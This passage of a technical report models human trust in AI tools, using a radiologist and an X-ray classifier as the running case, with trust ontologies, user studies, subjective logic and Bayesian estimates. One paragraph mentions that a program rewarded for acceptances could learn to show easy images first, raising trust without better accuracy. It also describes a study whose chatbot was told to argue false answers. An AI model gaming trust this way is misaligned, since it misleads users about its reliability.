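Weak trust is by definition a kind of social trust, which requires the trustee to be an agent, yet Amaral and colleagues also extend it to cars and clocks through their producers' commitments. One person could therefore label an attitude to a classifier as ground trust while another labels the same attitude as weak trust. Using one entry for ground trust in the classifier and another for weak or strong trust in the supplier avoids this ambiguity.

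### Degrees and influences

ONTrust has four measures. Trust degree applies to the attitude as a whole, and the others apply to the beliefs within it. Belief intensity is how strongly the trustor holds a belief, and performance level is how well she believes the trustee can do the task. Manifestation likelihood is how likely she thinks a capability or weakness is to show itself. For example, a driver may know that his car can get a flat tyre but think it unlikely on this trip.

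Belief intensity and performance level are easy to confuse, but describing the radiologist requires both. She is sure that the classifier does badly on portable images, so her belief intensity is high and the performance level she attributes to the classifier is low. A new colleague might also think it does badly but be unsure, so evidence that would change the colleague's mind might not change hers.

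Amaral and colleagues do not prescribe a scale for the degree of trust. A system could use low, medium and high, or a number from 0 to 100. They also give no formula for calculating the degree from the beliefs, so a program needs another method to estimate and update it.

Beliefs come from somewhere, and ONTrust represents their origins as influences. Each influence links a source to a belief and has a weight. The sources are of four kinds:

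- **Other trust relations.** Citizens who trust the central bank are more likely to trust the currency.
- **Mental moments.** These are perceptions, emotions, desires and other beliefs of the trustor. A person who badly wants to travel may trust an email that offers an implausibly cheap trip.
- **Trust calibration signals.** The trustee sends these deliberately, either to show that it is trustworthy or to communicate uncertainty. A supplier might publish its security measures or admit that a diagnosis is uncertain.
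- **Trustworthiness evidence.** This includes certificates, recommendations and a record of past performance.

The trustee creates signals to influence trust, whereas evidence results from what the trustee has done. Recording which of the two a belief depends on would help someone judge whether the trust is warranted.

The definitions work better for reasons to trust than for reasons to distrust. Amaral and colleagues define trustworthiness evidence as evidence that someone should trust the trustee, but one of their examples is a doctor who is untrustworthy because patients can rarely get an appointment. When they model Brazilian voters' trust in electronic voting, they mark each influence as positive or negative, and the only negative ones are mental moments, such as concern about corruption. A hospital could record the radiologist's experience of errors as a perception, which is a mental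 moment, or as negative evidence about performance. It would need a convention, because a search for one type of record would miss the other.

Context is also less explicit than in the four-place account. Amaral and colleagues treat it as the combination of the trustor's intention and the influences on her beliefs. For instance, Nat trusts Carl to drive her to the airport in sunshine but not in snow, because her perception of the weather changes her belief about how well he can drive. In the scanner case, "portable" could be part of the intention or of an influence, so a program would have to check both.

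### What a program may infer

Amaral and colleagues checked their diagrams by translating them into Alloy, a modelling language with a tool that generates examples that fit a model. They searched the examples by hand for any that made no sense. The diagrams linked each case of trust to a trustor, an intention and a set of beliefs, but did not require the intention and beliefs to belong to that trustor. A program could therefore have accepted an entry in which the radiologist's trust in the classifier contained the supplier's intention and a colleague's beliefs.

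They added a rule that the intention and beliefs that make up a person's trust must belong to that person. The rule would catch mistakes such as merging two users' records. However, the formula they print tests only the intention, so a developer would have to add a similar test for the beliefs.

Inference is also limited because trust is not symmetric. A child may trust her father to lift a heavy object, but he does not trust her to lift it. Trust can be mutual, as when two parents trust each other to look after the children, but a program needs evidence for each direction.

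Trust is also not transitive. If Alice trusts Bob to do something and Bob trusts Charlie to do it, Alice may still not trust Charlie, because she may judge him differently than Bob does. If a radiologist trusts the head of her department, who trusts the classifier, a program should not conclude that the radiologist trusts the classifier too. At most, it could record that her trust in the head of department influences what she believes about the classifier.

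Ding and Finin give an example of how a chain can mislead. One agent tells a second something it believes. The second considers the first honest but not necessarily right, so it reports the first agent's belief to a third without adopting it. The third considers both agents believable and adopts the belief. A program that assumed every agent in the chain shared the belief would be wrong about the second.

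Dzbor and colleagues suggest two exceptions, in which trust in an ontology extends to the statements inside it, and trust in a creator extends to what that person creates. They offer these as illustrations and do not specify when they apply. Neither rule would be safe to apply in the scanner case. Trust in the classifier as a whole does not extend to its outputs on portable images, and someone can trust a supplier and still doubt one of its products.

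Similarly, Amaral and colleagues argue that a belief about a category can influence trust in one of its members without determining it. For example, a person who trusts adults in general to lift something heavy may not trust an adult who is ill. The radiologist's distrust of portable images as a class is therefore a reason to check a particular output, but does not show that she thinks that output is wrong.

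### Patients' trust in an AI diagnosis

To show how the ontology works, Amaral and colleagues model an online experiment that Juravle and colleagues published in 2020. Participants read eight hypothetical medical scenarios, each with a first and a second diagnosis, and rated their trust in each diagnosis from 0 to 100% after reading it. Depending on the group, the diagnoses came from a human and then an AI, an AI and then a human, or two humans. People trusted human diagnoses more than AI ones, and diagnoses of low-risk diseases more than those of high-risk ones. A second opinion that confirmed the first raised trust more when it came from a human, especially for high-risk diseases.

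The model has two separate trust relations, with the same patient and the same intention, which is to have a disease diagnosed:

| | Human doctor | AI doctor |
|---|---|---|
| Capability belief | Can diagnose accurately | Can diagnose accurately |
| Intention and commitment | The doctor's own | Indirect: those of the hospital that provides the service |
| Agreement | Employment contract with the hospital | No clear agreement |
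| Kind of trust | Strong | Weak |
| Performance level | High | Medium |
| Trust degree | High | Medium |

The influences on trust in the AI include the severity of the disease, whether the AI gives the first or second opinion, its track record, an explanation of how it works and the patient's trust in the hospital. Familiarity with technology usually increases trust in computer systems, but the experiment did not confirm this for an AI diagnosis.

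The classification as strong or weak trust is open to question. ONTrust defines strong trust as depending on an agreement between the trustor and the trustee, but the patient is not a party to the doctor's employment contract with the hospital. If that contract is enough, a contract in which a supplier guaranteed the AI's accuracy to the hospital should be too. Baratella and colleagues do classify a person's trust in her self-driving car as strong because of her contract with the manufacturer. The experiment measured how much people trusted each diagnosis, but the results Amaral and colleagues report do not show that the lack of an agreement explained the difference in trust.

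The model also does not set the weights of the influences, which have to be measured by experiment. *American public opinion on artificial intelligence in healthcare*, which summarises the same set of experiments, reports that even telling participants that the AI had outperformed the human doctor barely changed their trust in it. An ontology can store this influence with a low weight.

Survey results suggest that a record should also describe the AI's role. In *Public Perceptions of AI in Medicine and Implications for Future Medical Education*, 524 people chose the arrangement they would trust most for a complex diagnosis. Of these, 62.8% chose a doctor working alone, 26.7% chose a doctor who then used AI to confirm the diagnosis, and 7.8% chose an AI whose diagnosis a doctor then reviewed. The last two arrangements involve the same parties in a different order, and an entry that named only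 "AI" as the object of trust would not record that difference.

### A trust record for the scanner case

The following record describes the radiologist's distrust of the classifier on portable images. The field names are illustrative, so anyone using ONTrust's OWL file would have to match them to its identifiers.

```json
{
  "trustor": "radiologist 4",
  "trustee": "X-ray classifier, version 2",
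  "intention": "sort X-ray images correctly",
  "situation": "image from a portable scanner",
  "belief": {
    "kind": "capability",
    "about": "sorting images from portable scanners",
    "performance_level": "low",
    "intensity": "high"
  },
  "influence": {
    "kind": "mental moment",
    "source": "saw repeated errors",
    "weight": "high"
  },
  "trust_degree": "low",
  "attitude": "distrust",
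  "relies_on_output": false,
  "complaint": "unreliability",
  "own_words": "It keeps getting the portables wrong.",
  "asserted_by": "radiologist 4",
  "recorded_at": "2026-10-05T14:20:00Z"
}
```

| Field | What it contains | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| `trustor`, `trustee` | The person and the object of trust | ONTrust |
| `intention` | The goal | ONTrust |
| `situation` | The context | Added, from the four-place account of Baratella and colleagues |
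| `belief` | The belief affected, with two of its measures | ONTrust |
| `influence` | The reason she holds the belief | ONTrust |
| `trust_degree` | The strength of the attitude | ONTrust |
| `attitude` | Trust, distrust or no expectation yet | Added |
| `relies_on_output` | Whether she acts on the output | Added |
| `complaint`, `own_words` | The type of fault, and her description of it | Added |
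| `asserted_by` | The source of the record | Added, following Dzbor and colleagues |
| `recorded_at` | The time of the record | Added |

Her attitude to the classifier on fixed scanners needs a second record, with a different situation, belief, influence, degree and attitude. If the supplier releases version 3, a program can find every record about version 2 and prompt the users who hold those attitudes to say whether their view has changed. It should keep the old records, since they show what users thought at the time.

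The `asserted_by` field distinguishes the radiologist's own statements from inferences about her. If a program had created the record because she overrode ten outputs, the field would contain the program's name and `own_words` would be empty. A second program could then treat the record as a guess to confirm with her.

The record also stores the user's attitude separately from her behavior. Baratella and colleagues argue that a person who keeps looking for evidence that someone is trustworthy does not really trust them. By that rule, many of the hospital staff in the nurse scheduling study would count as distrustful, although they saw checking as part of the job. So a program should not set `attitude` to "distrust" just because a user checks the output.

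Some users cannot say whether their complaint concerns the model, the product or the company. In the electronic voting example, Amaral and colleagues follow the original study in treating the voting technology and the electoral authorities as a single composite trustee, and they add beliefs about its parts where they can. Such a user's complaint could likewise be recorded as concerning "the classifier and its supplier" until someone finds out which of them she means.

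### What the ontology leaves open

ONTrust has no class for distrust. Amaral and colleagues use the word once, when they list the prediction of trust and distrust in social networks as future work. The closest match in the model is a low degree of trust, which is a poor substitute because they define a capability belief as a belief that the trustee can do what the trustor needs. The radiologist believes that portable images cannot do what she needs. Strictly speaking, her attitude is not ground trust of any degree, so the record above stretches the definition to include it.

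A low degree could also describe a newcomer who has no firm opinion. Leaving out the newcomer's belief would be ambiguous too, because it might mean that the newcomer has no opinion or that nobody has asked. Ding and Finin distinguish between an agent that believes a statement, one that disbelieves it, and one that does neither because it has not yet encountered it. They note that an agent cannot list everything it does not know. The value "no expectation yet" should therefore appear only when someone has asked the user and the user has said so.

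The `attitude` field is the simplest fix. A more thorough one would add a class for distrust, made up of an intention and at least one negative belief about the trustee's capabilities, vulnerabilities or intentions. This class would fit the rest of the model and show explicitly what a complaint is about. It would also help with mixed feelings, because a user could have both positive and negative beliefs about the same images, and a program could respond to each separately.

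ONTrust also does not establish whether trust or distrust is warranted, because it records the trustor's beliefs, which may be false. To find out whether the radiologist is right, the hospital has to compare her record with the classifier's measured error rates, which must be stored in a separate field or database.

The evidence for the ontology is limited. Amaral and colleagues validated it by simulating it in Alloy and by modelling the two published cases, electronic voting and AI diagnosis. They list earlier applications in fields such as requirements engineering, but they do not report validating it in a running system. Simulation can show that the model excludes nonsensical combinations, and the two cases show that it can describe attitudes other researchers had already analysed. Neither shows that two people would record the same complaint in the same way, and the low agreement among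 trained coders in the Reddit and nurse studies suggests that they often would not. A hospital could test this by having two staff members independently code the same fifty complaints and comparing the results field by field. If they agreed on the trustee and the situation but not on the kind of belief, the first two fields would be safe to search, but a person would have to review the third.

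## Estimating trust from what users say and do

The radiologist's trust record shows low trust in the classifier on portable images because she said so. Most users won't fill in a form after every image, and their views change as they see more outputs, so a program that keeps these records current must estimate ONTrust's "degree of trust" from other signals.

### Signals of trust

In *Whether to trust*, Frame, Coulthard and colleagues (2024) separate three things that researchers measure as trust. Declared trust is what people say they trust. Demonstrated trust, which is close to reliance, means taking a risk on the system's output. Trust is deserved if taking that risk proved worthwhile. Declared trust is an imperfect guide to a person's attitude because people report only what they are aware of and willing to disclose. Demonstrated trust is also imperfect because someone can believe a recommendation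 and still not manage to act on it.

The table lists signals that a program could log in the scanner case, with some of the other things that could produce each one.

| Signal | Example | Other possible explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Rating | The radiologist gives an output 2 out of 7 for trust | She means the whole product, or gives the answer she thinks the hospital wants |
| Acceptance | Her report agrees with the classifier | She had already reached the same answer; hospital rules require her to follow it; she is short of time |
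| Override | Her report contradicts the classifier | She knows something about the patient that the classifier does not |
| Checking | She opens an earlier scan or asks a colleague | She checks every case because an error would be costly |
| Statement | She types "Are you sure?" | She is curious about the reasoning |

Some scores with "trust" in their name do not involve a user. In *A Statistical Measure of Trust in Generative AI*, Ermilova, Yakupova and colleagues (2026) use a language model's internal values and the probabilities it assigned to each word or part of a word to estimate whether its answer is correct. Their score, calibrated against a larger model, estimates trustworthiness, so it cannot replace an estimate of the user's trust. A program could compare the two estimates to see whether she trusts the right answers.

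### Trust over repeated decisions

Two laboratory experiments tracked how people's trust changed from one decision to the next. In the first, *User Trust Dynamics* (Yu, Conway and colleagues, 2017), 21 people acted as inspectors in a drinking-glass factory. They could not see the glasses. A simulated monitor turned on a warning light when it classified a glass as faulty, and the participants chose whether to pass the glass or examine it. They then learned the glass's true condition and rated their trust in the monitor from 1 to 7. Each person made 30 decisions with each of four monitors, which were right 100%, 90%, 80% and 70% of the time.

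Ratings of the 90% and 80% monitors settled after 20 to 25 decisions, and ratings of the 70% monitor took slightly longer. By the end, average trust across the monitors rose almost exactly in line with their accuracy. Errors had more effect than successes. With each person's ratings rescaled to run from 0 to 1, one error lowered trust by an average of 0.17, two in a row by 0.32 and three in a row by 0.58. Four successes in a row raised it by only 0.20, and a fifth added almost nothing.

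Yu and colleagues conclude that each consecutive error reduces trust more than the one before. Their averages support this only for the third error, which added 0.26 to the loss of trust, compared with 0.15 for the second. Runs of three errors are rare when a monitor is right at least 70% of the time, so the 0.26 figure is probably based on few cases.

Errors also did less damage to trust as people gained experience, an effect the researchers call the inertia of trust. Successes had the most effect between about the tenth and eighteenth decisions. A rating from a user's first few decisions is therefore a poor guide to where her trust will settle.

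The second experiment, which Yu, Berkovsky and colleagues (2019) describe in *Do I Trust My Machine Teammate?*, used the same task with 30 people and seven monitors, whose accuracy ranged from 30% to 90%. It shows how often people followed the light at each level of trust:

| Trust rating | Followed the light, decisions 1–5 | Followed the light, decisions 26–30 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 (trust) | 97.3% | 98.3% |
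| 4 (neutral) | 90.5% | 71.7% |
| 1 (distrust) | 79.7% | 46.5% |

At first, even people who gave the lowest rating followed the light four times out of five. By the end they followed it about half the time, as they would have if they had ignored it and guessed. They could have done better, since doing the opposite of what a 30% monitor advised would have been right 70% of the time.

People also reported how accurate they thought each monitor was. On average, the share of decisions in which they followed it was about 0.52 plus 0.47 times that estimate. Someone who thought a monitor was right only 30% of the time would be expected to follow it in about 66% of decisions. A program that treated that compliance rate as the person's estimate of the monitor's accuracy would overstate the estimate by about 36 percentage points.

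Another problem with the 2017 experiment is that its reliance score cannot distinguish complete trust from complete distrust. The score is the absolute difference between the number of decisions that followed the monitor and the number that went against it, divided by the total number of decisions. Someone who follows all ten recommendations scores 1, and so does someone who does the opposite all ten times, because the score measures how consistently the monitor's advice determined the decisions.

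From the nineteenth decision onward, this score correlated strongly with rated trust (0.76 to 0.92, depending on the monitor). Yu and colleagues infer that a system could track trust from behavior without asking the user. But they correlated averages over all participants, smoothed over ten decisions at a time, so that part of the experiment has only about seven data points, and these overlap heavily. The result does not show that a program can estimate one person's trust from ten of her decisions.

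In the 2019 experiment, trust tended to rise when accuracy was above about 70% and fall when it was below. In the earlier one, the turning point was between 70% and 80%. The classifier's accuracy on portable images is close to that range, but unlike inspectors who could see only a light, the radiologist can read the image herself and may expect much better than 70%.

### Choosing between two sources of advice

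An acceptance is better evidence of trust when the user had a real alternative. Frame and colleagues gave users one in a system that recommends ways to sleep better, such as less caffeine or more daylight. The changes were ranked twice, once by a program using rules that sleep experts had checked and once by a machine learning model using the participant's own data. The system displayed both rankings on a grid, with the rules on the vertical axis and the model on the horizontal one.

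When a participant chooses a change that both programs rank highly, we can't tell which program the participant trusts. Choosing a change that only the model ranks highly requires what the researchers call a leap of faith.

Ten healthy adults aged 40 to 55 took part in a three-month pilot. They collected at least a month of baseline data, chose their changes and spent a month trying to carry them out. Each change had a score from 0 to 3 from each program, and the researchers calculated three measures:

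- **Intention.** The average model score of the changes a person chose, divided by their average rules score. One participant's choices averaged 0.5 from the model and 2 from the rules, a ratio of 0.25. Another's averaged 2.5 and 2.25, a ratio of 1.1. Only two of the ten had a ratio above 1.
- **Follow-through.** The same ratio, but with a score of 0 for any change in which the person had not improved on their baseline by the last week. The first participant's ratio fell to 0, the second's rose to 1.2, and three people were now above 1.
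- **Outcome.** The share of the variation in sleep improvement that the participants' average scores accounted for. For the model's scores and total sleep time, it was 0.58 when the researchers counted everything people had chosen and 0.76 when they counted only what people had carried out.

The outcome figures are only suggestive because the study had ten participants and no comparison group, and Frame and colleagues expect a considerable placebo effect. The first two measures can also be interpreted in other ways. The researchers told participants to choose changes that they understood, could control and were motivated to make, so a low ratio could mean that the changes the model ranked highest were inconvenient. The follow-through rule can also be misleading. Two participants had found other ways to keep cool, but their bedrooms became warmer during the study, which looks like a failure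 to act.

The comparison itself would work well in the scanner case. If the radiologist recorded her own reading before seeing the classifier's, a program could analyze only the images on which the two readings differed. Frame and colleagues mention an existing measure, Weight on Advice, that uses the same idea to calculate how far people adjust a decision after receiving advice.

### Following an assistant that is always wrong

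Unlike the inspectors in the glass factory, who learned the truth after every decision, people who ask a chatbot for advice often never learn whether it was right. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), Jones, Wong and colleagues tested how much this matters. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions about science, logic and general knowledge, then discussed five of them with a chatbot. The researchers told the chatbot which answer to argue for, whether or not it was correct. In the first four conversations, the chatbot was always right in some groups and always wrong in others. In the fifth conversation, it always argued against the participant's original answer.

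The table gives the share of participants who adopted the chatbot's answer in the fifth conversation.

| Experiment and question | Told the right answers? | Chatbot right four times | Chatbot wrong four times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: one of their least certain answers | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| 2: one of their least certain answers | No | 90% | 89% |
| 3: a right answer they were sure of | Yes | 67% | 21% |
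| 3: a right answer they were sure of | No | 38% | 48% |

Without feedback, the chatbot's record made no significant difference in either experiment, although participants showed some awareness of it. In the second experiment, they rated how often the chatbot had said incorrect things at 4.0 out of 7 if it had always been wrong and 3.0 if it had always been right. In the third, when the chatbot disagreed with them in the early conversations, participants who received no feedback adopted 81% of its true answers and 48% of its false ones. Those who had been given false answers still followed the chatbot in the last conversation about as readily as those whose chatbot had told the truth. Jones and colleagues suggest that participants were sure enough to keep their own answers but not sure enough to conclude that the chatbot was unreliable.

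Even after feedback, people's behavior did not fully match their opinion of the chatbot. In the first experiment, people who had learned that the chatbot was wrong four times out of four rated their likelihood of following its advice in a real situation at 2.5 out of 7, but 61% of them adopted its next answer. The researchers would have expected about 40% by chance. These participants had averaged only 21% confidence in their own initial answers to that last question. In the third experiment, where people began 95% sure, 21% of the corresponding group adopted the chatbot's answer. How far people follow a system evidently depends on their confidence in themselves as well as their opinion of the system.

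A fourth experiment compared a chatbot with human advisers. When the adviser disagreed with participants in the first conversation, 83% adopted the chatbot's answer and 50% adopted the human's. Trust in the chatbot therefore started high, before it had a track record. The researchers conclude that people mostly lose trust in such systems rather than gain it, although one exploratory comparison found that trust rose after a run of good advice.

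The experiments used five short conversations in one session and offered no money for right answers, and most participants were students at one American university. The chatbot had also been instructed to argue for false answers, and ordinary mistakes might persuade fewer people. Still, the results give designers a reason to distinguish the errors a system makes from those a user discovers, because only discovered errors reduced reliance.

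### What compliance and silence show

The figures from the 2019 inspection experiment make it possible to calculate how much a single decision reveals. Suppose a program considers it equally likely that a user would rate a system 7 or 1. In the last five decisions, people who gave a 7 followed the light 98.3% of the time, and people who gave a 1 followed it 46.5% of the time. Bayes' rule, which revises a probability in light of new evidence, gives the probability that she would rate it 7:

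- If she follows the system: 0.983 / (0.983 + 0.465) = 0.68
- If she goes against it: 0.017 / (0.017 + 0.535) = 0.03

One override is much stronger evidence than one acceptance. Five acceptances in a row would raise the probability to 0.98, provided the decisions are independent. But if the alternative to a 7 is a neutral 4, they raise it only to 0.83.

These inferences are usually weaker in real work. If the radiologist would have given the same answer without the classifier, she would accept its output whether or not she trusted it, so her acceptance would leave the probability at 0.5. She might also override the classifier for reasons other than distrust. If a radiologist who fully trusts it still overrides one output in ten because she knows the patient's history, an override would lower the probability to 0.16 instead of 0.03.

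Silence is even harder to interpret. In the chatbot experiments, the chatbot's assigned answer differed from the participant's original one in three out of five conversations, but participants explicitly disagreed in only 31% of all conversations. So in at least about half of the conversations where the answers differed, participants never said they disagreed. Some had probably changed their minds, and others may have kept their doubts to themselves. Probing questions were a more common form of doubt, appearing in about half of all conversations, and a program that waited for an open objection would miss them.

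Compliance is good evidence of reliance when the user first reached a different answer and was free to keep it. It is weaker evidence of trust, since some study participants followed a chatbot they considered unreliable. A user who says nothing may trust the output, may have missed an error, or may have noticed one and moved on.

### Counting evidence for and against

Subjective logic, which Jøsang set out in *A Logic for Uncertain Probabilities*, is a method for reasoning with beliefs that may rest on little evidence. It represents a belief about a statement as an opinion with separate values for belief, disbelief and uncertainty. In the scanner case, the statement could be "the classifier will be right about the next portable image".

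Let *r* be the number of times the user has seen the classifier be right on such images, and *s* the number of times she has seen it be wrong. Then:

- belief = *r* / (*r* + *s* + 2)
- disbelief = *s* / (*r* + *s* + 2)
- uncertainty = 2 / (*r* + *s* + 2)

The three values always add up to 1. Jøsang (2016), in *Subjective Logic*, converts them into a single probability by multiplying uncertainty by a base rate and adding the result to belief. The base rate is the probability someone would assign with no evidence. With two possible outcomes, it is often 0.5.

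The 2 in the formulas is a convention. *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026) gives the general version, in which *W* replaces the 2 and *a* is the base rate. The expected value is (*r* + *aW*) / (*r* + *s* + *W*), and a larger *W* makes uncertainty fall more slowly as evidence accumulates.

The table applies the formulas to four users, with a base rate of 0.5.

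| User | Right | Wrong | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No experience | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Much mixed experience | 40 | 40 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.50 |
| Mostly good experience | 18 | 2 | 0.82 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.86 |
| Mostly bad experience | 2 | 18 | 0.09 | 0.82 | 0.09 | 0.14 |

The first two users have the same expected value, so a program that stored only that number could not tell them apart. But if each of them saw one more error, the newcomer's expected value would fall to 0.33 and the experienced user's only to 0.49. The experienced user might also benefit from knowing what distinguishes the 40 images the classifier got right from the 40 it got wrong.

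In *Uncertainty Characteristics of Subjective Opinions*, Jøsang, Cho and Chen (2018) call a lack of evidence "vacuity" and a conflict in the evidence "dissonance".

Subjective logic only partly settles whether trust and distrust need separate scales. Its three values (belief, disbelief and uncertainty) add up to 1, so belief and disbelief cannot both be 0.8, although the two-scale model of trust allows this. Strong reasons on both sides appear as two values just under 0.5. This works well if trust is an expectation about how often a system will be right, since nobody can expect it to be right 80% of the time and wrong 80% of the time. It works less well for the vigilance and fear that psychologists associate with distrust.

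A program can also recover the counts from an opinion. *Flow-based reputation with uncertainty* (2014) shows that *r* is twice the belief divided by the uncertainty, and *s* is twice the disbelief divided by the uncertainty. A trust record can therefore contain either the counts or the opinion, but the expected value alone is not enough. jsonld-ex's *JSON-LD Extensions for AI/ML*, a draft format for data about machine learning, includes fields for belief, disbelief, uncertainty and the base rate.

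Other work applies subjective logic to the system instead of the user. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) uses measurements from a running system to revise confidence in the claim that it is safe. A hospital could keep one opinion based on the errors the radiologist has seen and another based on all the errors its auditors have found. A large gap between the two would suggest that her trust was poorly calibrated.

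### Updating the estimate

Every opinion in subjective logic corresponds to a Beta distribution, a curve that shows how likely each possible success rate is. When the base rate is 0.5 and *W* is 2, the distribution's first parameter is the number of successes plus one, and its second is the number of errors plus one. The mean is the first parameter divided by the sum of both.

Suppose a program starts with Beta(8, 2) as its estimate of the radiologist's trust in the classifier on portable images, as if she had seen seven successes and one error. The program counts each new error twice because people react more strongly to errors than to successes.

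| Event | Calculation | Distribution | Mean | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | Beta(8, 2) | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| She sees three errors | 2 + (3 × 2) = 8 | Beta(8, 8) | 0.50 | 0.13 |
| She sees three successes | 8 + 3 = 11 | Beta(11, 8) | 0.58 | 0.11 |

Three errors lowered the mean by 0.30, and three successes raised it by only 0.08. She would need to see 21 more successes in a row for the mean to return to 0.80.

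The program should keep separate distributions for images from fixed and portable scanners. If both started at Beta(8, 2), three errors on portable images would leave the user's estimated trust on fixed scanners at 0.80. With a single distribution, those errors would lower it to 0.50. Three successes on fixed scanners would then raise her estimated trust on portable ones, even though she had seen no new evidence about them.

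The model reproduces some of what Yu and colleagues found in 2017. A double-weighted error lowers the mean of Beta(8, 2) by 0.13. The same error lowers the mean of Beta(80, 20), which starts at the same value but represents ten times as much experience, by less than 0.02. This resembles the inertia of trust. But the model does not match the experiment on consecutive errors. In the worked example, the three errors lower the mean by 0.13, 0.10 and 0.07, whereas in the experiment the third error did the most damage. The Beta calculation also gives the same result regardless of the order of events, so it cannot represent any effect specific to consecutive errors.

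Counting errors twice also lowers the mean in the long run. For a classifier that is right 70% of the time, the mean would eventually settle near 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.6), or 0.54. That might predict a wary user's trust well, but it underestimates the classifier's accuracy. A designer should choose the weight by comparing the model's predictions with users' ratings, and should never use the weighted figure to measure performance.

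A program could add the estimate to the trust record for portable images in a form like this:

```json
{
  "estimate": {
    "start": [8, 2],
    "errors_seen": 3,
    "successes_seen": 3,
    "error_weight": 2,
    "mean": 0.58,
    "uncertainty": 0.11,
    "asserted_by": "trust estimator, version 1"
  }
}
```

Storing the original counts and the weight lets someone recalculate the estimate if the weight turns out to be wrong. The counts should include only errors and successes the radiologist knows about. If she accepts a wrong output and nobody tells her it was wrong, she has no reason to trust the system less.

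### Inferring trust as a hidden state

The Beta estimate depends only on how the classifier performed, and ignores what the radiologist did next. A hidden-state model uses both. It treats trust as a quantity that nobody can observe directly and has three parts:

- **States.** The levels of trust a person might have.
- **Transitions.** The probability that she moves from one level to another after an event such as an error.
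- **Observations.** The probability of each action or rating at each level of trust.

A simple version for portable images could have two states, "trusts" and "distrusts". Suppose the program estimates a 0.80 probability that the radiologist trusts the classifier, and she then sees an error. If an error makes 30% of trusting users distrust the classifier and has no effect on other users, the probability falls to 0.80 × 0.70 = 0.56.

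The program then watches what she does with the next portable image. Suppose trusting users override 10% of outputs and distrusting users override 60%. Bayes' rule gives the new probability that she trusts the classifier:

- If she overrides: (0.56 × 0.1) / (0.56 × 0.1 + 0.44 × 0.6) = 0.18
- If she accepts: (0.56 × 0.9) / (0.56 × 0.9 + 0.44 × 0.4) = 0.74

The program repeats both steps after each image. It can use a rating or a spoken complaint in the same way if it has an estimate of how often people at each level of trust would give that rating or make that complaint.

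Two early models of this kind come from robotics. OPTIMo (Xu and Dudek, 2015) infers a person's trust in a robot using a Bayesian network, a set of variables linked by probabilities. The trust-POMDP (Chen et al., 2018) also models the robot's choice of action. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a standard way to plan without being able to see the true state. It adds a set of actions and a reward for each result, and chooses actions by weighing their rewards across all possible states.

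The program could ask the radiologist a question. Suppose interrupting her has a loss of 1 and acting on a wrong assumption about her trust has a loss of 10. After her override, the program estimates an 82% chance that she distrusts the classifier and an 18% chance that she trusts it. Assuming distrust has an expected loss of 1.8, so asking has the lower expected loss. If she overrides again with no new error in between, the chance that she trusts the classifier falls to about 3%, the expected loss falls to 0.3, and the program should stop asking. A full POMDP would also account for how each action might change her trust later.

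If the program earned a reward whenever the radiologist accepted an output, it could learn to show her the easiest images first, which would raise her trust without improving the classifier. A reward for correct final decisions would encourage this only if higher trust led to better decisions.

The chatbot experiments suggest two adjustments when estimating trust in language models. The starting probability of trust should be high, because most participants followed the chatbot in the first conversation. The transitions should depend on whether the user learns of an error. Participants in the second experiment received no feedback, and their reliance showed no systematic change across conversations even when the chatbot was always wrong. A trust model in which every logged error reduced trust would have predicted a steep decline.

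### Where the estimates go wrong

A single trust score for a system can hide differences in how much users trust its parts. In the sleep study, participants could delete any of their baseline data they thought was inaccurate, and nobody did. Frame and colleagues treat this as a sign of trust in the data. But most participants then gave more weight to the rules than to the machine learning model when choosing what to change.

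Users may not know which fault they have found, either. After the first chatbot experiment, participants whose chatbot had always been wrong rated the likelihood that its false statements were mistakes at 5.7 out of 7 on average, and the likelihood that someone had instructed it to mislead them at 5.9. They clearly had a low opinion of the chatbot, but a program could not have used that opinion to decide whether to enter unreliability or deception in the trust record.

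Estimates also go out of date. The more evidence a Beta distribution contains, the less new evidence changes it, which is a problem if the supplier replaces the classifier. One remedy is to discount old evidence. If the program halved the counts behind Beta(11, 8) when version 3 arrived, the distribution would become Beta(6, 4.5). The mean would hardly change, from 0.58 to 0.57, but uncertainty would rise from 0.11 to 0.19, and the radiologist's first experiences with the new version would count for more. The right discount depends on how much the new version differs from the old one and whether she knows about the change.

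Asking users to rate their trust often would keep an estimate current, but it burdens them. Some participants in the 2017 experiment thought 30 decisions were too many to make with one monitor, and Yu and colleagues suggest asking for a rating only after every third decision.

The hardest problem is that different causes can produce the same behavior. Three radiologists might accept the same wrong output because one trusts the classifier, one has forty images left to read and one works under a rule that forbids overrides. Recording more of their decisions would not separate them, because all three would go on accepting. To tell them apart, a program needs to log other data, such as each radiologist's own first reading, her confidence in it, the time she spent on the image and whether she was free to disagree. It can also ask each radiologist how much she trusts the classifier, and keep both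 her answer and its own estimate if they conflict.

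## Deciding whether to change the answer

Suppose the classifier reports a collapsed lung and the radiologist replies, "I don't think that's right." Her reply is a challenge, a message in which a user doubts or rejects an output. It is evidence about the image as well as about her trust in the classifier. If a program changed the finding after every challenge, it would replace right findings with wrong ones, but if it never did, it would keep errors she had caught. Whether it should change a finding depends mainly on how much more often she challenges wrong findings than right ones.

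### A challenge as evidence

Suppose the hospital's past cases show that she challenges 60% of the classifier's wrong findings and 20% of its right ones. Out of 1,000 findings on images from fixed scanners, 900 are right and 100 are wrong, so she challenges 180 right findings and 60 wrong ones. A challenged finding is therefore right with probability 180 / 240 = 0.75. Out of 1,000 findings on portable images, 700 are right and 300 are wrong, so she challenges 140 right findings and 180 wrong ones. The probability that a challenged finding is right is then 140 / 320 ≈ 0.44.

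| Probability that a finding is right | Fixed scanner | Portable scanner |
|---|---|---|
| Before she responds | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| After she challenges it | 0.75 | 0.44 |
| After she lets it pass | 0.95 | 0.82 |

The same words from the same person leave the first finding probably right and the second probably wrong.

In general, let *a* be the classifier's accuracy and let *k* be the rate at which she challenges wrong findings divided by the rate at which she challenges right ones. Here *k* is 3. Bayes' rule gives the probability that a challenged finding is right:

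*a* / (*a* + *k*(1 − *a*))

If she challenges right and wrong findings equally often, *k* is 1 and the formula gives *a*, the original accuracy. Her challenge then supplies no evidence, however firmly she words it. A challenged finding is more likely wrong than right only if *k* is greater than *a* / (1 − *a*), which is 9 for fixed scanners and about 2.3 for portable ones.

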